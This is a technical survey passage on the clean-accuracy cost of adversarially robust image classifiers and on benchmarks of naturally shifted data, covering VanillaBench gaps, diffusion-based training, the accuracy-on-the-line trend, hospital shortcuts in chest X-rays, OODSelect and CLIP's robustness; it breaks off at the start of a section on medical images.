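Researchers have to measure how much accuracy networks lose on photographs when they are made robust, because it can't be derived from the proofs. RobustBench lists each robust network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack, but not the accuracy of a comparable standard network. A clean accuracy of 84% therefore doesn't show whether the network lost two points or ten by being made robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models.

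### The gap to standard networks

Bunzel subtracts a reference accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy, so a gap of −5 means the model gets five fewer clean images right in every hundred than the reference. One reference is the published accuracy of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture. Another is the highest standard accuracy on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. The leaderboard has four tracks, each with its own dataset and perturbation budget. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points.

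| Track | Robust models | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

A few robust models beat the reference for their architecture, but by 0.4 points at most.

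The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the best standard models are larger and were trained on far more data. CoCa, for example, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.00%, was pretrained on billions of web images. Bunzel also runs the comparison without standard models that used extra data, but this filter evidently lets models like CoCa through, because the highest score on each of the four tracks is the same with and without it.

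The architecture columns come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 94 of the 184 models in these columns, however, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related one. For WideResNet-70-16, which has 70 layers and 16 times the usual width, Bunzel used the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%. A standard network of the larger size might well do better, in which case the table understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

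On CIFAR-100 the substitution seems to have caused the opposite error. The leading robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its reference. That makes the reference 95.34%, exactly the smaller network's score on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so a network of this family almost certainly doesn't reach 95% there. The mean gap of −17.47 is therefore probably too large. The −13.96 in the next column avoids the problem but is based on only ten models.

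The reference scores also come from older training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose the original weights in a standard software library over newer ones from an improved recipe. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks were trained on extra data. Better-trained references would make most of the gaps larger.

Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, which are the safer source. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%.

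### The current records

The newest model in Bunzel's copy of the leaderboard dates from 2024. The top model on each track uses MeanSparse, which is applied after adversarial training and replaces feature values close to their average with the average, so that small disturbances don't reach the next layer. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the top model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It mislabels about 13 times as many clean images as the best standard model. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

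*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 76.4%. The method changes only how a trained robust network makes its final decision. It picks the class whose average representation is nearest to the image's, instead of using weighted sums. It computes these averages partly from the training set and partly from the batch being classified, whose images it groups by the original last layer's predictions.

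The averages jump whenever one of those predictions changes, which makes gradients uninformative. Wang therefore attacks two stand-ins, the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, then adds the gradient-free Square Attack. This is more careful than running PGD alone, but attacks on stand-ins can miss weaknesses of the real model, so the 76.4% may be a looser upper limit than the leaderboard's 75.28%. The model's prediction for one image can also depend on which others are in the batch.

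The method raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. Its best robust accuracy on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images was 60.6%, below the leaderboard's record.

### A cost with several possible causes

A leaderboard can show that robust networks are less accurate, but not why. Overlapping classes, too little data and too simple a model would each make a robust network less accurate than its reference. The listed networks also differ from their references in data, training time and often architecture, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to a single cause.

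Telling the three explanations apart requires changing one factor at a time and seeing whether the gap shrinks. The largest recent gains came from changing the data and network size, which is relevant to two of the explanations.

### More images and larger networks

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Most of the recent progress has come from training a diffusion model on those images, using it to generate millions of new labeled images, and then using both sets for adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists results for several versions of this method, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

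| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together down the table. The step from the first row to the second is the most informative, because the network became slightly smaller and still gained 6.5 points of clean and 8.1 points of robust accuracy. Much of the accuracy lost in the first row therefore had some cause other than a conflict between the two goals. The later rows change several things at once, including the length of training. Training time alone seems to matter less, since doubling it with a million synthetic images added only 0.3 points of clean and 0.6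 points of robust accuracy.

This supports the finite-data explanation, but the diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs, so its images contain no new observations of cats or trucks. They more likely help by making the training set harder to memorise, which would reduce robust overfitting. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that the synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that image quality may not be the main reason they help. The table can't show how much of the gap the extra data closed, because it omits standard networks trained on the same synthetic images, and those might have improved too.

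In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how far this approach could go by fitting formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of the data. The formulas helped them use computation more efficiently, and their best CIFAR-10 network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. But the formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting close to this limit would take an impractical amount of computation.

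They then tested people on attacked images that had fooled their network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attributed this to perturbations that had changed an image so much that it no longer showed its original class. A classifier that reports what such an image now shows is marked wrong, so 100% isn't a sensible target at this perturbation budget. At least for ambiguous images of 32 × 32 pixels, their claim also conflicts with Yang and colleagues' view that different classes lie safely more than two budgets apart. The 90% limit is extrapolated from networks that scored far lower, and the human test was small.

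### Diffusion representations as training targets

A diffusion model computes its own representation of an image while removing noise from it. Huang and colleagues used this representation as an additional target for adversarial training. For each training image, they gave a frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy copy and recorded the activity of one of its middle layers, r(x). They gave the classifier the attacked image x′ and trained it to produce a representation h(x′) from which a small extra network P could recover r(x):

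$$L=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\cos\big(P(h(x')),\,r(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the added term rewards the classifier for keeping the diffusion model's features under attack. The diffusion model and P are needed only during training, so classification takes no more compute than before.

With 50 million synthetic images, the extra target raised the vision transformer's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. This is the paper's best CIFAR-10 result, but its robust accuracy is about three points below the leaderboard record. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt-B network with synthetic data improved from 74.40% to 76.30% clean and from 54.34% to 56.42% robust. The largest clean gain came with the least data, when a WideResNet-34-10 trained without synthetic images went from 84.62% to 89.18% clean and from 55.27%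 to 57.71% robust.

Huang and colleagues chose diffusion features because they seemed to be varied and partly robust. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, though it was far less robust than an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training usually makes a network's representations of different images more alike, and using the diffusion features as an extra training target partly counteracts this.

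They also measured how many directions of variation in its representation a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network with ordinary adversarial training needed 14, and adding the diffusion target raised this to 42. Adding only synthetic images lowered it to 11, so the two uses of a diffusion model appear to affect features differently. In one robust network, accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as they restored more directions, which suggests that attacks disproportionately exploit directions that contribute little to clean accuracy.

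A control experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, compared with 64.09% for the diffusion target and 63.35% for no extra target, so exposure to noise doesn't explain the benefit. However, the diffusion model also receives the image's correct label, so some of the gain may come from label information in the target rather than from better visual features. Testing a diffusion model that doesn't receive labels would help separate the two.

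### Combining two classifiers

Another way to soften the trade-off is to keep a standard classifier and a robust one and mix their outputs. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, does this without further training of either network. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{standard}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}(x).$$

Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.6. On a clean photograph of a cat, the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while the robust network gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.35. The mixture gives "cat" 0.61 and "dog" about 0.27, so the standard network corrects the robust one's mistake. Under attack, the standard network gives "dog" 0.99, but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.10. The mixture then gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.46, so its prediction is still correct, by a narrow margin. This works only if the robust network is more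 confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS enlarges this difference in confidence by transforming the outputs before mixing them.

In Bunzel's table, MixedNUTS's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.27 points below that of the best standard model, which puts it at 95.23%. This is the smallest gap among the 98 models on the ℓ∞ track. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with a standard one and can use the standard network's non-robust features whenever the robust network is unsure, so the small gap isn't evidence that robust features are sufficient for near-standard accuracy.

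### New training objectives

Other methods change the loss so that a single network keeps more of its clean accuracy. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) found that the class scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 changed less on average when an attack succeeded than when it failed. They concluded that the network had learned to ignore these perturbations too thoroughly, so it lacked the information needed to place the decision boundary correctly.

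A simpler explanation, which the measurement doesn't rule out, is that images near the boundary need only a small change in score to get a new label, while images with very high scores can change a great deal and keep theirs. The training method can be useful even if its motivation is wrong.

Their method adds a penalty for uneven change along the path from the clean image x to the attacked image x′. Let z be the list of class scores and x̃ the image halfway between them. The loss is

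$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(2[z(\tilde x)-z(x)],\;2[z(x')-z(\tilde x)]\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. If a score falls by 2 along the path, the penalty is zero when it falls by 1 in each half, and positive when it falls by 0.2 and then 1.8. The scores may therefore change, as long as they change steadily.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead examined which training images need full-strength perturbations. They identified images that the network misclassified with only a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing or removing the perturbations on these images hardly changed the final robustness, but doing the same to the other images damaged it badly. The fragile images are probably a small part of the training set, which would also help explain why they matter so little. The resulting method uses weaker perturbations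 on the fragile images. It also makes two altered copies of each image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. It then trains the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the average of its predictions for the two copies before the attack, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

Both papers report results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

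| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| With the penalty of Wang and Liu | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| With the method of Wang, Ye and colleagues | 83.69% | 47.94% |

The gains are small, and they vary with the starting method. When Wang and Liu added their penalty to TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 79.67% to 80.02%, but robust accuracy fell from 47.62% to 47.47%. With another objective, MART, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, their best combination raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points. After the move to a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the 2026 method raised clean accuracy only from 87.49% to 87.54%, and robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

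Results reported for the same method differ by a similar amount between papers. On a slightly different network, Wang and Liu (2025) report 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy for the strongest version of their method, while Wang and colleagues list it at 82.27% and 50.75%. Wang and colleagues' own method reaches 82.76% and 51.65%. Its lead in clean accuracy is about half a point over the figure they list for Wang and Liu's method, but only 0.13 points over the figure Wang and Liu report.

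Neither paper tested its method with millions of synthetic images, and gains from a new objective may not survive at that scale. Huang and colleagues give the example of IKL, a loss that modifies the divergence term in TRADES. Without synthetic data, IKL raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.7. With 20 million synthetic images, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3. The diffusion target still improved clean accuracy, but its robust gain also shrank, from 2.4 points to about half a point. Some new objectives may therefore work partly by compensating for a small training set.

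### Robustness during fine-tuning

Many practitioners now start from a large pretrained network and *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked robustness during this process. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million images, on five datasets with standard training, using seven methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing updates only the last layer. The other methods train a small number of weights, such as the constants added in each layer (BitFit) or small modules inserted between layers (adapters and Compacter). They measured robust accuracy every 50 steps early in training, using 15-step PGD attacks with a budget of 1/255.

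On Caltech256, a dataset of 256 object categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps under four of the methods. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. Even the 25% peak is low, because the attacks used a perturbation budget an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Robustness peaked and declined this way across datasets and methods, usually within the first three passes through the data.

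Robustness fell more sharply on some tasks than on others. On CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the pretraining data, it stayed fairly stable while accuracy rose by its last two points. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it dropped steeply as accuracy rose by its last ten points. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that the network first reuses robust features from pretraining and then adds fragile details that separate similar classes.

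That interpretation fits the results, but the experiments didn't test what the network had learned. The successful attacks late in fine-tuning could also be adversarial bugs. Repeating the shifted-label experiment with those attacks would help settle this.

The choice of method also mattered. The study scored each method by the area under the curve of its best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. BitFit scored highest on CIFAR-10, with 0.21 against 0.11 for full fine-tuning. Compacter scored highest on the bird species, with 0.15 against 0.09. Linear probing was among the weakest on both.

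To explain why updating more weights might reduce robustness, the study adapts the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its many weak features of mean η. A pretrained linear classifier gives each of d weak features a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. For 99% accuracy, the study derives the requirement

$$\eta\ \ge\ \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

Full fine-tuning (k = d) doubles every weight here, which leaves the sign of the sum, and so every answer, unchanged. The requirement should still be 2.33/√d. The formula wrongly implies that full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with weaker, more fragile features, because its derivation treats the second copy of each feature as an independent measurement. The derivation therefore can't explain the experiments.

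The study also fine-tuned networks on one style of image, such as clip art or photographs, and tested them on other styles of the same objects. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy, levelled off at a lower value and declined only slightly at the end. Accuracy fell steeply in mid-training only under adversarial attack.

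## Benchmarks of naturally shifted data

Researchers use many shifts, such as moving from photographs to clip art, to compare a network's ordinary accuracy with its accuracy on different data. The best-known test sets keep ImageNet's classes and change something about the images. Others test a real task on data from a new hospital or region. In most of these sets, nobody picked the images to fool a network, so the scores are closer to the network's accuracy in use than robust accuracy is.

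### What each test set changes

The mildest shift comes from collecting a new test set in the same way as the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet. They built ImageNetV2 from photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The accuracy of the best network they tested fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on ImageNetV2.

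Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on their new test images to those images being slightly harder than the old ones. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. Overfitting to the old images through a decade of tuning does not fit the results well, because the newest networks should then have lost the most accuracy, and they lost slightly less than older ones.

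Other test sets make larger changes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for OpenAI's original CLIP, a network that learns by matching images to captions, and for another early version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

| Test set | What changes | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on LAION-400M |
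|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera angles and positions | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to be hard for a ResNet-50 | 31.4% | 21.6% |

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier and helps explain why both versions score higher on it than on ImageNet. Both are small models from 2021. A network trained only on ImageNet loses much more accuracy on sketches. One with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would score roughly 14% on sketches.

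ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet's test images. Geirhos and colleagues reported an error score of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50 on this test set, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Newer networks do much better, partly because many were trained on such corruptions.

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice. FMoW contains satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018, and networks are scored by their accuracy in the worst region. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs, and its test images come from camera traps that were absent from training. In Camelyon17, networks predict whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, and the test samples come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. In the comparison by Li, Kumar and Pathak, networks with standard training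 lost about 17 points of accuracy at the new hospital and 24 on the satellite images.

### Accuracy on the line

Although every network did worse on ImageNetV2, their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could predict a network's new accuracy from its old one, in percentage points, with a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

Taori and colleagues reported similar patterns in 2020. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for them across many more shifts, using over 3,000 trained models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a line accounts for.

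| Ordinary test → shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → re-collected CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW → later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam → new cameras, pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam → new cameras, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

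Miller and colleagues stretch both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. On ImageNetV2, this gives a better prediction for a method from before deep networks that Recht and colleagues also tested. The method's accuracy was 35.1% on the original test set and 24.1% on ImageNetV2. The formula above predicts 18.8% on ImageNetV2, while a line on probit axes through just two networks, the best one and AlexNet, predicts about 25%.

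A simple case explains how such a line can arise. Let the two classes be Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights w then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

If the shift doubles σ, the number in brackets halves whatever the classifier's weights. A classifier that scored 97.7% falls to 84.1%, and one that scored 84.1% falls to 69.1%. If accuracy after the shift is plotted against accuracy before it on probit axes, all the classifiers lie on one line. They do so whichever features they use, because this shift makes every feature less reliable by the same factor. A good fit to a line is therefore weak evidence that networks use the right features.

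If the noise grows more in some directions than in others, two classifiers with equal accuracy on the original data can differ in accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues think this partly explains why the linear relationship between the two accuracies is much less regular for CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise.

### Effective robustness

A network can do well under a shift simply because it is a better network. *Effective robustness* removes that part by measuring the height above the line:

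$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{shifted accuracy}-\text{the line's prediction from ordinary accuracy}.$$

Suppose network A scores 80% on ImageNet and 71% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so A's effective robustness is 2.4 points. Network B scores 85% and 74%. The line predicts 74.15%, so B has almost no effective robustness. B is still the better choice for classifying the new photographs, because it gets three more in every hundred right. Effective robustness is useful for finding out whether a training method improves accuracy on shifted data by more than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

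By this standard, few methods designed for distribution shift had helped by 2020. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each containing several domains. Carefully tuned standard training matched the best specialised methods.

### When the line breaks

On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital is not linearly related to ordinary accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% there. Much of this variation remained after they averaged ten training runs per model, and also when they pretrained the networks on ImageNet. Heavy data augmentation reduced it. Networks with the same ordinary accuracy had probably learned different features.

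*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a reversal of this relationship on satellite images, where networks with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift. This happened when the training data both linked regions with labels and contained labels that the researchers had corrupted with a probability of 0.5. Across more than 400 models, the correlation was negative for networks that had memorised all the wrong labels. It was weakly positive for networks that stopped short of memorising them, and positive when the labels were clean.

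To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the class, called *nuisance features*. Suppose it gives an input a score of +1 and puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 400 nuisance features. If a distribution shift moves each feature by 0.5 against its weight, the score falls by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2, to −1, and the predicted label changes. With only 100 such features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the label would stay the same. Small adversarial changes add up in the same way, except that an attacker chooses them.

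In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. Few real datasets have as much label noise as the satellite experiment, however, so the result doesn't show that the two accuracies often move in opposite directions.

### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

A spurious feature can also reverse the relationship. For example, a core feature and a spurious feature might each have variance 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, matching the label. After the shift, the spurious feature's mean changes sign.

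| Weight on the core feature | Weight on the spurious feature | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |

The more a classifier uses the spurious feature, the better it does on ordinary data and the worse it does after the shift. If a benchmark contained a strong shift of this kind, ordinary accuracy should not predict shifted accuracy so well. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most leading benchmarks don't contain one. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the datasets they checked still show that relationship.

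This would explain why standard training did so well in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. A method that makes a network ignore shortcuts can't help much if the shortcuts still work on the test set. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend building test sets around events that change the correlations, such as a pandemic.

### The hospital as a shortcut

Chest X-rays are the standard medical example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) combined images from hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. A network could identify which hospital an image came from, and the hospital helped predict the diagnosis.

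In an invented example, hospital A contributes 1,000 images, 300 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000, 20 of which do. A classifier that recognises only the hospital would give every image from A a higher score than any from B. It would rank a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one 76% of the time, counting ties as half. At a single new hospital, it would do no better than chance.

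Medical treatment can also introduce a shortcut into images. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of collapsed lungs in which many positive images showed a chest tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube could miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an average over all patients can hide such failures. Suppose model A scores 60% on every kind of image at a new hospital. Model B, which has higher ordinary accuracy, scores 80% on three quarters of the images and 50% on the rest. B's average is 72.5%, so it still appears to generalise better, although it does worse than A on a quarter of the images.

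Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted test set for such images. It trains hundreds or thousands of models and records which images each one gets right. It then picks a subset s of fixed size S that makes the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy as low as possible:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{ordinary accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on } s\big)\qquad\text{with } |s|=S.$$

They test the chosen images on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

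| Shifted test set | Images or comments | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (new camera trap) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
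| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 on the subset. The subset's correlation stayed negative when the search and the test used different families of architecture. Random subsets gave strong positive correlations, and the images that models most often got wrong gave correlations near zero, so the subset isn't just a collection of hard images.

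MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This figure refers to average accuracy over that subset of patients. The share of patients for whom a better model is actually worse may be much smaller, because the search for that subset can include many images that every model gets right, which barely affect the correlation.

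A negative correlation also doesn't prove that the models used a shortcut. Two hospitals may apply a label such as "no finding" differently. A model that had learned the first hospital's practice well would then do worse at the second, even if it used only the lung region of each image. The evidence comes from archived images, not from doctors using these models on patients.

### Why CLIP stood above the line

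CLIP was one of the clearest exceptions to the linear trend between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets. It can classify images without any training on ImageNet by choosing the caption, such as "a photo of a cat", that best matches each image. OpenAI's small CLIP model scored 56.0% on ImageNetV2, where the trend line from Recht and colleagues predicts 50.2%, and the difference was far larger on sketches.

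Captions and the variety of the training images were two possible reasons for CLIP's robustness. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues examined language supervision, the training loss and the training data, and found that the data played a key role. But LAION-400M may have helped just by containing images very similar to the test images. It has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP labelled about 35% of sketches correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when it had a duplicate.

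Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the similar images from a training set of 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training set, then retraining. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts about 14% on sketches, so its sketch accuracy was still 30 points above the line. Close matches therefore explain only about 5 of the original 36 points.

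However, the experiment removed only close matches, not all sketches. If it deleted a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and chairs stayed in the training data, and CLIP could have learned from them how drawings represent objects. The result rules out near-copying as the main explanation, but it can't show how CLIP would perform if it had never seen a drawing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this because they saw no clear way to decide which images count as sketches.

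The amount of training data doesn't explain the result well either. A model trained on the 100 million LAION images most similar to the test sets performed about as well as one trained on 200 million. Variety seems to help mainly when it includes the kinds of image in the test sets.

Effective robustness also depends on the baseline. The line describes networks trained on ImageNet, so their ImageNet accuracy is measured on the kind of data they were trained on. For CLIP, ImageNet is a new dataset. Adding ImageNet's training images to the 200 million from LAION raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet, 5.5 on ImageNetV2 and only 1.6 on sketches, and lowered it by 0.8 on ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 fell from 5.4 to 3.7 points even though accuracy rose. CLIP is therefore above the line partly because it had not been trained on ImageNet.

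### Test sets for models trained on the web

If a model's training data includes blurred and noisy photographs, ImageNet-C no longer tests it on anything new. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found LAION images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, or changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The models they tested averaged close to 60% accuracy or more on ImageNet-C and much less on the new images. Across nine models pretrained on two billion LAION images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on the new images, compared with about 10 on other shifted test sets.

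Li, Klein and colleagues treat the low scores as one sign that the distortions are new to the models. That evidence is partly circular, because they adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or a vision transformer did no better than chance. A separate measure of distance between sets of images is more informative, with LAION-C about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. But few classifiers will be used on mosaics of this kind, so LAION-C is a better test of how models handle unfamiliar images than of how they will perform in practice.

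Larger vision-language models still make mistakes that seem to come from shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested them on questions built around spurious cues, and the best model scored 37.9%. Because the questions concentrate on misleading cues, the score doesn't estimate how often such models fail on ordinary images. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models on the subsets OODSelect had found. The correlations were again positive, from 0.62 to 1.00, but they caution against reading this as robustness. The ordinary and shifted data may both have been new to the models, which had not trained specifically on either, or both may have been in their training data, since many of these datasets are public. A researcher who doesn't know what a model trained on can't tell which data is shifted for that model.

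### Finding the feature behind a drop

A score on a shifted test set shows how much accuracy fell, but not which feature failed. ImageNetV2 was meant to keep the same procedure, source and classes as ImageNet, yet accuracy still fell by more than ten points. Larger shifts change many things at once. A new hospital, for example, has different scanners, patients and labelling habits, any of which could cause a drop in accuracy.

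OODSelect narrows the search to particular images. In the camera-trap data, the images it left out tended to show bobcats in daylight near the centre, while those it chose included infrared photographs and pictures of partly hidden animals. In the X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. These patterns describe the images, and the network may have relied on something else the images have in common.

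Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also had language models propose descriptions that fitted the chosen images better than the remaining images, but the results were inconsistent. For a set of everyday photographs, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". Some features may have no description that a person would recognise. For example, networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but nobody has yet identified the visual features they use.

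## Tests of whether adversarial robustness helps under other shifts

Researchers have reported that adversarial training improves accuracy under some other shifts and reduces it under others. It should improve accuracy on blurred images or images taken in a new place if the features it suppresses also fail on those images. Accuracy could fall instead if the training leaves the network more dependent on the background.

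### Medical images under corruption

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes tissue slides, retinal scans, chest X-rays, CT slices and ultrasound. For each task they compared three networks with the same architecture. The first was a standard network that could use any feature. The second was trained with TRADES at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so it had to rely mainly on robust features. The third was trained only on perturbed images with random target labels, following Ilyas and colleagues, so it had to rely mainly on non-robust features.

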